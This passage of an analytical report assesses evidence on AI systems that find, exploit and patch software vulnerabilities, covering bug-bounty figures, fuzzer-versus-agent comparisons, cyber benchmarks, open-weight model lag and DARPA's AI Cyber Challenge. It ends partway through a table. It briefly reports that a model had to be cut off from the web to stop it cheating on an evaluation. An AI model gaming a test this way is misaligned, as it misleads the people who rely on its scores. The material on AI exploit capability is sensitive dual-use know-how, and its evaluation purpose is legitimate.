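Some of XBOW's statements don't fit its figures. In its post, XBOW claims that program owners confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue, but a few paragraphs later it lists 245 as informative or not applicable. It also says that owners rated the last 90 days' reports as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. Those ratings add up to 885, but only about 800 reports in total were accepted, marked as duplicates or still awaiting a decision. The severity counts must therefore include dozens of reports that companies had set aside.

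### A fuzzer and an agent on the same code

XBOW's record has no comparison group. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google runs on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. The systems are Fuzzilli, a fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines, and Big Sleep, which is based on a language model. Groß works at Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days.

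Fuzzilli and Big Sleep both look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts testing a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the new changes and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Both pass their results to ClusterFuzz, a Google system that does basic sorting of crashes and files reports in Chrome's public bug tracker. The comparison covers April to September 2026, because Big Sleep's automatic pipeline started in April.

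| What Groß counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

The lead changes at each step. Big Sleep filed more reports than the fuzzer Fuzzilli, but at first many of them concerned configuration and integration problems, such as a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings that did not yet work properly. These were legitimate bugs with little effect on security. Counting only the reports classed as vulnerabilities removes 78% of Big Sleep's total and 44% of Fuzzilli's, which puts Fuzzilli well ahead.

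That count still includes duplicates and reports of intended behaviour. Keeping only the reports that the tracker lists as fixed may not solve this, because the tracker can be misleading. ClusterFuzz filed one of Fuzzilli's bugs on 11 May, assigned it to an engineer, and closed it later the same day because the test case no longer caused a failure. No developer had touched the report. Groß thinks it was most likely a duplicate. The crash had produced a slightly different stack trace from an earlier report's, so ClusterFuzz did not match the two, and the fix for the earlier bug removed both.

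Groß therefore counted a bug as actionable only if nobody had marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour and at least one fix referred to it. By this measure Big Sleep leads Fuzzilli by 45 to 37, which Groß calls roughly a tie. Fuzzilli's count fell from 178 to 37, but many of the excluded reports probably described real flaws that Chrome's developers were already fixing, so the drop does not mean that its precision was 21%.

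#### How far the two overlap

Groß gives two estimates of the overlap. Searching the bug tracker for bugs that both systems had reported in the six months gave 25%. This method tends to underestimate the overlap, so Project Zero also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to estimate how many either approach could have found. The experiments gave roughly 60%.

The tracker records what each system found in production, while the experiments test what each is able to find. In production, if Fuzzilli catches a flaw within hours and a developer fixes it, Big Sleep may never analyze the faulty code. On either estimate, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one approach, and Groß recommends that vendors use both.

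The overlap also sets an upper limit on each system's recall, even though nobody knows how many flaws V8 contained. If 25% means a quarter of all the distinct vulnerabilities, the two systems shared about 16 and found about 66 in total. In that case, Big Sleep found at most 68% of the flaws in the new code (45 of 66), and Fuzzilli found at most 56% (37 of 66). Any flaws that both systems missed would lower these percentages.

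#### Why each finds flaws that the other misses

A mechanism that fails to block an unsafe setting may not cause a crash, so Big Sleep can find the problem by reading the code, while the fuzzer Fuzzilli has little to detect. A fuzzer, however, can trigger a failure that nobody would have predicted from the code.

Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, which reports on combining agents with a fuzzer for Java programs, describes a similar division between models and fuzzers. Models are good at structure and intent. They can build a valid ZIP archive with a harmful file inside, or work out from the source code which conditions an input has to meet. Fuzzers can try millions of variations per second. Seven vulnerabilities in the team's benchmark turned up only when the two worked together. So even adding up what a model and a fuzzer find separately can understate what they could find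 together.

#### Why there is no cost comparison

Equal bug counts would mean little to a vendor if one system cost a hundred times as much to run. Groß does not compare the costs, because Google has put some effort into making ClusterFuzz efficient but no similar effort into Big Sleep, so a comparison now would partly measure how much engineering each had received. Neither system aims for the lowest cost per bug.

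### Findings that people checked one by one

In May 2026 Carettoni and Trummer of the security consultancy Doyensec published a test of two commercial AI platforms, Aikido and XBOW. They drew two open-source web applications at random from a list of 442. Fider collects user feedback, and Photoview is a photo gallery. Each platform received the source code and a running copy of both applications. Doyensec's staff then checked every finding by reading the code and, where possible, trying to reproduce the flaw, and a colleague reviewed their verdicts.

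| Platform | Findings | Real | Precision | Real and more than "informational" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aikido | 51 | 49 | 96% | 41 (80%) |
| XBOW | 32 | 31 | 97% | 23 (72%) |

The last column, based on Doyensec's severity ratings, shows how much harmless findings can matter. Doyensec counted every real finding as correct, but rated those with no real impact as informational, such as one that revealed a trivial piece of information. Many informational findings would probably not count as vulnerabilities under the CVE Program's rules.

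The platforms were less reliable at rating severity than at identifying whether a flaw existed. Doyensec changed the severity rating of 15 of Aikido's real findings and 10 of XBOW's, nearly always lowering it. The platforms' ratings generally did not seem to reflect how sensitive the exposed data was. XBOW's total of 31 real findings also includes seven in Fider that had the same root cause, and counting those once would reduce the total to 25. Carettoni and Trummer did not check Aikido's 49 real findings for shared causes in the same way, so the two totals are not strictly comparable.

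Aikido paid for the study and could decide whether Doyensec published it. Aikido also had a say in some of the constraints, but Carettoni and Trummer say it had no part in collecting or presenting the results. The sponsorship is a reason to be cautious about Aikido's lead in the number of findings, but it matters less for precision, where XBOW did slightly better.

It is also unclear how much of XBOW's result came from software alone. Its report on Fider arrived five days after the scan ended, and the summary listed fewer findings than the table. Doyensec could not tell whether the mismatch was a counting error or the result of somebody editing the report. If XBOW's staff removed false findings, the 97% describes the service customers buy rather than the agent alone.

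The Android study by Wang and Zhou reports equally high precision, but the evidence is weaker because they judged the findings themselves. Their system, A2, reads an app's code and lists suspected flaws, then other agents try to prove each one on a simulated phone. On 160 real apps, A2 listed 136 candidates and rejected 29 as false. Wang and Zhou judged 104 of the remaining 107 to be real, or 97%. If all 29 rejections were correct, the checking stage raised precision from 76% to 97%.

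Lbath and colleagues credit this study with the first expert-level result for unattended discovery. But Wang and Zhou judged the findings themselves, and A2 had a working proof for only 57 of the 104 flaws. Oddly, all three mistakes were among the 60 findings that A2 reported as proved, while the researchers accepted all 47 that it had not proved. This may be partly because 22 of the 47 concerned network traffic, which the simulated phone could not intercept. Still, 53% of the 107 findings had both a working proof and the researchers' approval, and the 97% figure depends on their judgment of the 47 unproved findings.

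### What high precision leaves unknown

At least 96% of the findings that Aikido and XBOW each reported in the same two applications were real, yet Carettoni and Trummer could match only seven findings between the tools. If those matches are complete, Aikido missed 24 of XBOW's 31 real findings, and XBOW missed 42 of Aikido's 49. The true gap is probably smaller, because Doyensec had little time for the matching and suspected that a closer look at root causes would reveal more overlap. Part of the gap may also come from the set-up, because XBOW could test with only one user account, which makes it harder to notice that one user can see another's data. A customer who saw only the 96% or the 97% could not tell that either tool might have missed flaws the other found.

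Recall can be measured in tests on known flaws. A2 found 47 of the 60 labelled vulnerabilities in Ghera, a collection of deliberately vulnerable Android apps, for a recall of 78%. With its stronger configuration, it could prove only 34 of the 60, so recall falls to 57% if only proven flaws count. Neither percentage applies to the 160 real apps, because nobody knows how many flaws they contained. Wang and Zhou also had to exclude apps larger than 5 megabytes, because the models could not process that much code at once.

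Some kinds of flaw are more likely to be missed than others. The 13 that A2 missed in Ghera mostly depended on things that are hard to see in one app's code, such as how Android switches between apps or which part of a program makes a request. Logic bugs are also likely to be missed. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. If Greeter let any visitor read everyone else's private messages, it would still run normally. A system that reports only what it can prove with a crash could therefore have 100% precision and never find a flaw of this kind.

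Often the clearest sign that a search missed a flaw is that a later search finds it. Before the 372 reports arrived, pancake had spent years checking radare2 with static analysis and fuzzing, and early in 2026 had fixed all the bugs found with OpenAI's Daybreak. Some of the 372 may be in newer code, but unless nearly all of them are, the earlier searches missed hundreds of bugs, however accurate their reports were.

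## Benchmarks and what their scores show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, so testers can count the flaws that a system misses, which is usually impossible on real software. But testers also choose the programs and what to tell the system, which can make the task much easier than a real search.

### What the system gets and what it has to produce

Most benchmarks in this field set one of six kinds of task. The table shows what each would look like for Greeter.

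| Kind of task | What the system gets | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling a snippet | One function cut out of Greeter | The label "vulnerable" or "safe" |
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | A small server built like Greeter, with a secret string hidden behind the flaw | The secret string |
| Reproducing a described flaw | Greeter's code and a note that it copies names without checking their length | A name that crashes this version but not the repaired one |
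| Finding, exploiting and patching | Greeter's code, often with a running copy | A flaw, a working exploit or a fix, depending on the task |
| Predicting an input | Greeter's code and one condition in it | A name that makes the condition true |
| Handling a planted flaw | A copy of Greeter from which somebody has removed the length check | A proof or a fix |

Labels are easy to grade, but they are a poor measure of how well a system will do in a real search. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which detectors trained on single functions did badly on whole projects. One likely reason is that a single function often doesn't contain enough information to determine whether it is vulnerable. For example, Greeter's copy is safe if the code that calls it has already shortened the name, but a system given only the copy cannot check this.

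### Puzzles and described flaws

Cybench is a collection of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles from four competitions. A model's score is the share of puzzles it solves on the first attempt without guidance. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum score by June 2026. Doroshenko reports in a newsletter that, in a run by Lyptus Research, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every puzzle in InterCode-CTF, an older and easier collection.

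The number of attempts matters when comparing such scores. If a system succeeds with probability *p* in each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A system that solves a puzzle 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 20%, but its pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds, is 83%. Laboratories have published cybersecurity scores based on 1, 8, 12 and 16 attempts.

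CyberGym uses 1,507 flaws that developers have found and fixed. The AI system receives the old code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51%, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, and Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions warns against comparing these scores with the first published results, which cover only 300 of the tasks.

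Microsoft's MDASH, which combines several models and specialised agents, scored 88.45% on CyberGym in May 2026, about five points above Mythos Preview. AI Era's *CyberGym Benchmark* treats this lead as a measure of what a scaffold adds. The evidence for this is weak because MDASH also uses more than one model, and because published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 alone vary by more than five points, from 66.6% to 74%.

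Other benchmarks start from a known flaw and require a working exploit. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, and awards points for up to 16 increasingly serious capabilities the exploit gains. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, and counts only exploits that let the attacker run code of their choice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym's makers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow such an exploit in the default setting, so the maximum score in that setting is well below 100%. If the same limit applies to OpenAI's run, Astra exploited about two thirds of the flaws it could have.

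### Finding flaws without a description

BountyBench takes its tasks from bug bounty reports and tests finding, exploiting and patching flaws separately. Each flaw has a monetary value, so a score can be an amount of money as well as a percentage. These scores can differ widely. If a program had one flaw worth $10,000 and nine worth $100 each, an agent that found only the $10,000 flaw would have found 10% of the flaws but 92% of their total value.

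Anthropic's SCONE-Bench also measures success in money, specifically the simulated funds a model steals. It contains 405 Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model receives a contract's code and has to find and exploit the flaw. Mythos Preview exploited every contract tested. However, the original thefts are public, so a model's training data may include accounts of some of them.

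CVE-Bench, a set of 40 web applications with known flaws, can test different things depending on how it is run. OpenAI runs 34 of the applications without giving the model a description of the flaw or the source code, so the model has to find the flaw before it can exploit it.

The newest broad comparison is Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which tests finding and patching bugs together. These are some of its results as of 5 November 2026:

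| Model | Accuracy | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder | 80.36% | $3.66 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.98% | $1.34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.86% | $5.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.31% | $3.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76.25% | $0.13 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 75.36% | $0.05 |
| Kimi K3 | 75.24% | $2.13 |

The models' costs vary a hundredfold, but their scores are within about five points of each other. Either the models are almost equally good at such tasks, or nearly all of them fail the remaining tasks. A combined score also doesn't show whether a model failed to find the bug or failed to fix it.

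### Planted flaws

Benchmarks built from past flaws depend on how fast people find and disclose those flaws. CyberForge avoids this dependence by having agents plant new flaws in real C and C++ projects. An agent makes a small change, such as weakening a length check. The project's own tests must still pass, so that the flaw stays hidden in normal use, and a proof of vulnerability must work on the altered version but not on the original.

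Of 16,172 attempts, only 1,034 passed, covering 80 projects and 63 types of weakness. Agents that worked in a single pass produced code that compiled and passed the project's tests 68.2% of the time, but none of these changes introduced a provable flaw.

CyberForge is meant for training models rather than ranking them, so it has no leaderboard. Training on records of successful repairs raised a mid-sized open-weight model's score on a separate patching benchmark from 58.0% to 72.7%.

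A benchmark of planted flaws could measure recall for those flaws, but precision would be harder to measure because the original project may contain real flaws that are not on the testers' list. It is also unclear how closely planted flaws resemble natural ones. The CyberForge team found that its changes were about as localised as real fixes, but a flaw in a small piece of code can still be very hard to find. The team also cut off network access while collecting its training records, because an agent with internet access could compare the altered project with the public original.

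### SWE-Test: predicting inputs

An agent that finds nothing may have misunderstood the code, failed to build a suitable input or looked in the wrong place. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these failures by measuring three abilities: understanding code, correcting an attempt after feedback, and choosing which parts of a program to explore.

Most of the tasks concern branches, the points where a condition determines what a program does next. Suppose Greeter has a formal greeting for names that start with "Dr" and contain a hyphen. The agent receives the code and the location of this condition, and has to write a name that triggers the formal greeting. In real programs, the input may have to pass through several files and functions before it reaches the condition, and any of them may reject it.

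To make the tasks, the researchers ran a fuzzer on real C and C++ programs until it reached a branch that no earlier input had reached. They kept the successful input secret. That input proves that a solution exists, and because no answer is public, a model cannot have memorised one. The 60 tasks come from 16 programs, including PHP, encryption libraries and font software.

| Mode | What the agent gets | What it mainly tests |
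|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | The source code and a target branch | Understanding code |
| Feedback-enabled | The same, plus a tool that reports how close an input comes to the target | Correcting an attempt |
| Online Arena | The source code, a coverage tool and the inputs from 72 hours of fuzzing, but no target | Choosing what to explore |

In the first two modes, an agent gets 2 points if its input takes the target branch, 1 point if it only reaches the function that contains the branch, and less than 1 if it covers part of the route. The pass rate counts only tasks with the full 2 points.

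#### Results with a fixed target

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, run in the Claude Code scaffold, had the highest pass rate with feedback, solving 33 of the 60 tasks (55.0%). It solved 30 without feedback. Most other models gained much more from feedback. GLM-5.1, for example, went from 1 solved task to 14. The average pass rate for the seven models in Claude Code rose from 19.3% to 36.4%.

Feedback raised the share of attempts that reached the right function from 62.6% to 75.2%, and the share of those that then took the branch from 30.8% to 48.4%. Even with feedback, more attempts reached the function but did not take the branch (163 of 420) than failed to reach the function (104), so finding the relevant code was not the main difficulty overall. This varied by program, and on the SQL parser 82% of attempts never reached the right function. Kimi K3, unusually, reached the right function less often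 with feedback (31 times) than without it (42), but still solved more tasks.

The scaffold mattered about as much as the model. Kimi K2.6 solved 35.0% of the tasks in Claude Code, 16.7% in its maker's own scaffold and 3.7% in Terminus 2. Higher reasoning effort also helped, at least with feedback. GLM-5.1 scored 25.0% at low effort and 38.3% at high effort.

The researchers tested only models from DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen, so the 55.0% does not measure the best models of late 2026. Each configuration had one attempt at each of 60 tasks, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. A more important limitation is that the targets were branches rather than vulnerabilities, and a fuzzer had already reached all of them. The fixed-target scores show how well an agent can work out an input by reasoning, which is useful for finding and proving flaws. Shi and colleagues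 describe the task as a proxy.

#### The 12-hour arena

In Online Arena nobody picks a target. Five models each spent 12 hours on each of 11 programs, trying to reach code that 72 hours of fuzzing had not reached and looking for bugs along the way. The score is the share of the remaining gap in coverage that the agent closes:

reward = (final coverage − starting coverage) / (100 − starting coverage)

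An agent that raises coverage from 60% to 72% scores 0.30, because it gains 12 of the 40 percentage points that remained. The benchmark averages this score over four ways of measuring coverage. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview had the highest average, 0.31.

The agents also found 13 distinct bugs in six of the programs, which the researchers confirmed by hand. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview found seven, GLM-5.2 five, Kimi K2.6 four, DeepSeek V4 Pro two and Qwen3.7-Max none. These add up to 18 detections because some models found the same bugs. That is one detection per 37 hours of running time.

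Higher coverage did not reliably lead to more bugs found. On CPython, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most coverage and found no bugs, while Qwen3.8-Max-Preview gained a third less and found two.

The arena comes closest to a real search, because its bugs were real and previously unknown. But the agents looked for all kinds of misbehaviour, so some of the 13 bugs may not be vulnerabilities. The researchers do not report how many false findings they rejected, or what a fuzzer would have found in another 12 hours.

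### Objections to benchmark scores

#### Models may know the answers

Many benchmark tasks come from public puzzles and flaws, whose solutions may be in a model's training data. Peng and colleagues (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, found a solution-leakage rate of about 14% for a frontier model on InterCode-CTF. That rate is too low to explain a score of 100% by itself, but high enough to change the ranking of models with close scores.

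The usual remedy is to choose tasks that became public after the model's training data ended. Cybench uses puzzles from 2022 to 2024, and CVE-Bench uses flaws from May and June 2024. This works only until the next generation of models, so benchmarks need new tasks regularly.

OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this version, compared with 100% on the original, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorised answers could explain part of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Running both versions on a model trained before either set of flaws became public would help separate the two explanations.

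A model can also look up answers during a test. To stop *GLM-5.3* from cheating in one evaluation, Z.ai let it reach only a short list of websites needed for installing tools.

#### The description does part of the search

A CyberGym task includes a description of the flaw, so the system doesn't have to discover it. Shi and colleagues add that an agent gets no credit for finding a different, genuine flaw. Epoch AI points out that the prompt doesn't make clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic found that frontier models crash the program in more than 95% of tasks when any crash is accepted, so some failures may be due to the unclear prompt.

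To address this, CyberGym also reports a test without vulnerability descriptions, in which agents received only the latest code of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which led to 7 confirmed zero-days, and GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which led to 22. Both models found four of the same zero-days, so the total was 25. CyberGym concludes that its scores correlate strongly with the ability to find flaws in real software.

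The test shows that these agents could find new flaws without a description. It is much weaker evidence that models better at reproducing described flaws are also better at finding new ones, because it compares only two models.

#### The scores reach their maximum

Once several models score close to the maximum, a benchmark can no longer rank them. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 on newer exploit benchmarks, yet in spring 2026 some people concluded that GPT-5.5 was as good. Epoch AI explains that both models were near the maximum on several of the benchmarks then in use, and that some of the Mythos scores came from an earlier, weaker version.

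The highest achievable score on CyberGym may be below 100%. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the benchmark's vulnerability descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and it suspects that the benchmark is already saturated.

By June 2026, the best models had already saturated every benchmark for finding flaws in source code that Epoch AI knew of. SWE-Test has since added one that leaves room for improvement, at least for the models its makers tested. Harder tasks solve the problem only for a while. GPT-6 Astra has already reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, which was also new in 2026.

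#### The environment is prepared

Most benchmarks provide a program that is already built, ready to run and known to contain a flaw. On real software, an agent may spend hours getting a program to run and then find no flaws because it has none. An agent that knows a flaw exists can also keep looking until it finds one.

Because benchmark tasks are prepared in advance, two systems can attempt exactly the same task under the same conditions. A benchmark can show that one system is better than another at that task, but not how either would do on unfamiliar software. In their survey, Lbath and colleagues treat benchmark results as supporting evidence only, and none of their main conclusions depends on those results except the rating for patching by open-weight models.

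#### False alarms usually don't count

A benchmark that records the share of tasks completed gives the same score to an agent that was right the first time and one that produced 50 wrong candidates before the right one. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the CyberGym paper reports 759 raw crashes for nine confirmed zero-days. Some of the other 750 may have been duplicates rather than false alarms, but people still had to sort through them.

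Such benchmarks award points only for an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one, so a false alarm earns nothing. This is a good way to test whether an agent can validate a real flaw. It doesn't test discovery, because every task contains a flaw and "nothing here" is never the right answer. Adding repaired programs to the tasks would fix this. An agent that reported flaws in 90 of 100 faulty programs and 80 of 100 repaired ones would then look much worse than one that reported flaws in 70 of the faulty programs and 5 of the repaired ones.

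### Which stage and autonomy level a score can support

A benchmark score is evidence only for the stages the system had to carry out. The table applies the A-scale to each kind of task, assuming nobody helps the system during the run.

| Kind of task | Stage tested | Highest level a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling a snippet | A small part of discovery, as somebody has chosen the code | A2 |
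| Capture-the-flag puzzle | Discovery and validation in a small artificial system | A3 |
| Reproducing or exploiting a described flaw | Validation | A3 |
| Finding flaws without a description | Discovery, plus validation or patching if the task includes them | A3 |
| SWE-Test with a fixed target | Building an input, which is one step in discovery and validation | A2 |
| SWE-Test's Online Arena | Discovery | A3 |

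The levels go no higher than A3 because someone has prepared each target. Lbath and colleagues seem to apply the scale in much the same way. In their list of dated results, they rate benchmark scores for discovery and validation A2 or A3, although they rate two scores for patching and checking patches A4. No benchmark with a fixed list of targets can support A5.

The correctness categories are harder to apply because they depend on precision, the share of a system's reports that are right. A CyberGym score of 83% instead means that the system completed 83% of the tasks.

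### How far open-weight models are behind

Benchmarks are better suited to comparing models than to predicting discoveries, so they can help to estimate how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Lbath and colleagues collected 104 record scores on 12 security benchmarks since 2024, each the best so far among models of its kind. They fitted the same straight-line trend to all of them:

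score = starting point of the benchmark + slope × (release date − delay)

The delay is zero for closed models and a single shared value for all open-weight ones. The best fit for that value is 7.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 10.0.

Other groups have made their own estimates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its figures in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI lists its October estimate in *Open-weight models*. The Decoder reported Lyptus Research's estimate in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested GLM-5.2.

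| Source | Basis | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | 12 benchmarks, record scores since 2024 | 7.6 months |
| AISI | 70 short tasks; GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated attacks on whole networks; GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Several benchmarks; GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | An index of cyber benchmarks; GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 291 timed tasks | 5.7 months |

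Part of the difference comes from the period covered. The 7.6-month figure is an average since 2024, while the other estimates describe one or two recent models. AISI measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so an average that includes that period would be longer than a current figure. The gap may have narrowed, but Epoch AI's later estimate of 6 to 7 months makes this uncertain.

How GLM-5.3 compares with closed models depends heavily on the test. Z.ai released it in August 2026, so a lag of 6 to 7 months puts it level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. But Lbath and colleagues also cite an Anthropic test on browser engine flaws, in which GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview, only four months older, did so in 14%. The two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

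The size of the gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3 is within about five points of the leader on CyberBench. But it was far behind the leading US models on ExploitBench in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Open-weight models may therefore be closer to the frontier in finding and fixing ordinary bugs than in building difficult exploits.

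AISI says its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up for them. It also gave every model the same number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), not the same budget. A long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the latter two being open-weight models. With equal spending, the gap might be smaller.

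### Cyber time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI explains its method in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It timed experts on more than a third of its short tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then worked out the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

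In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth per year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every 8 months, or less than threefold growth per year. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. If the trend also applies to open-weight models, their 7.6-month lag means they can handle tasks about a third as long as the best closed models can.

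Lyptus Research used a success rate of 50%, which gives longer horizons than a higher rate would. Its tasks came from seven benchmarks, including Cybench and CyberGym, and ten security professionals helped estimate the task times, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*. The best models of early 2026 had a horizon of about three hours, and horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

These horizons depend heavily on how much computing the model may use. When Lyptus Research raised the limit from two million to ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the rate of progress the group estimates, it would take about ten months of newer models to produce the same gain.

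AISI's tests also have few tasks left that are difficult for the newest models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can no longer calculate a time horizon.

These tasks, like most benchmarks, start from a prepared system with a known weakness, so a three-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can find every flaw that would take an expert three hours to find.

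## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge as a test of full automation

The systems that competed in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016 detected, exploited and patched flaws without language models. They used techniques such as fuzzing and symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and works out what value would lead the program down a chosen path. But the programs they analyzed were simplified and ran on DECREE, the contest's operating system. *ATLANTIS* (2025), by the team that won DARPA's next contest, describes the 2016 event as a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture.

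That next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, where their systems worked for about 143 hours. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated patching, reports that teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them. Trail of Bits (2025), which finished second, says the rules "strictly prohibited" human interaction.

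The organisers had planted flaws in the software, so they could compute recall for those flaws. Nobody could restart a stuck system or discard its false reports during the run. The contest is the clearest controlled test of full automation so far, because no other published test combines planted flaws with a lack of human intervention on real software at this scale.

### Targets and scoring

*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed account of the contest. They studied the finalists' code and the contest's records, and talked to the organisers and all seven teams. They are not independent of the contest, since they include Taesoo Kim of the winning Team Atlanta and staff of Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers.

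The final used 24 projects, including curl, the network analyser Wireshark and PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. Of the 63 known flaws, 40 were in C code and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of them by hand so that AI models could not have memorised the answers, and modelled them on past vulnerabilities.

In 16 of the 48 scored challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole codebase. In the other 32, it had six hours to examine a change to the code, as a developer might before accepting it. The changes with planted flaws were only 163 to 1,407 lines long. They accounted for 30 of the 63 planted flaws, so the organisers had already narrowed the search considerably for almost half of the flaws. Eight of the changes had no planted flaw, and for these a system should have reported nothing unless it found a real flaw that the organisers had not planted.

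The organisers supplied each scored project in OSS-Fuzz's format, with fuzz targets. They gave each team $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for using models. They also ran three unscored rounds in which teams could test and improve their systems.

| Result | Points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | An input that makes the program fail, for instance by crashing it |
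| Patch | 3 to 6 | A fix that removes the flaw and keeps the program working |
| Verdict on a warning | 0.5 to 1 | A correct judgement of whether a static analyser's warning is real |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | Correctly linking the results that concern the same flaw |

A system that proved Greeter's flaw could earn at most 2 points, while one that also fixed it could earn 8, plus a bonus for linking the proof to the patch. Proofs, patches and verdicts earned full points at the start of a challenge and half at the deadline.

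Another rule cut a system's total for each challenge if many of its submissions were wrong. A system that was right half the time lost 6% of its points, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Both figures fit this formula, where *r* is the share of correct submissions:

penalty = (1 − *r*)^4

This penalty is mild, and the contest penalized only wrong bundles heavily. A system whose reports were wrong half the time would have kept 94% of its points, though a maintainer would be unhappy with it.

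The final tested patches more strictly than the semifinal. In the semifinal, a system needed its own proof of a flaw to get credit for fixing it. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs. A Greeter patch that blocked only one 30-letter name would have failed if any team had submitted a different long name.

### How the leading systems worked

All three prize-winning systems combined models with conventional tools but gave the models different amounts of control. The table summarises the designs as Zhang and colleagues describe them.

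| System and team | Conventional tools | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis, Team Atlanta (first) | Several fuzzers, symbolic execution, static analysis | Write test inputs and input generators, pick out and prove candidates, write patches |
| Buttercup, Trail of Bits (second) | Fuzzers and a fixed workflow | Write test inputs and proofs, write patches |
| RoboDuck, Theori (third) | Fuzzers and a static analyser | Direct most of the work, from filtering candidates to writing proofs and patches |

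Team Atlanta included any technique that found something its other techniques missed. Its system, Atlantis, had eight patching agents with different designs and stopped as soon as one of them produced a patch that passed its checks. Trail of Bits divided the job into small, fixed steps and used models only where older tools fell short. It avoided the most advanced reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones could handle these steps.

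Theori's entry, RoboDuck, relied most on agents. They examined suspected flaws by working out how to reach the dangerous code and then how to trigger the failure. Theori (2025) describes RoboDuck as the only entry with a complete process for producing proofs without fuzzing or symbolic execution, although it also ran fuzzers.

A mostly conventional system could also find many flaws. BugBuster, by the team 42-b3yond-6ug, relied on fuzzing and program analysis for discovery and used models only for supporting tasks, such as writing sample inputs. It had the second-highest score for proofs, with 70.1 points to Atlantis's 79.6, and spent $1,100 on models, compared with $29,400 for Atlantis. But it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission process, and it finished sixth.

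### Flaws found and patched

The semifinal, held in August 2024, used five projects, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite3. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists did far better a year later. The semifinal total and the patching times come from the organisers' slides, Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

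| | Semifinal (2024) | Final (2025) |
|---|---|---|
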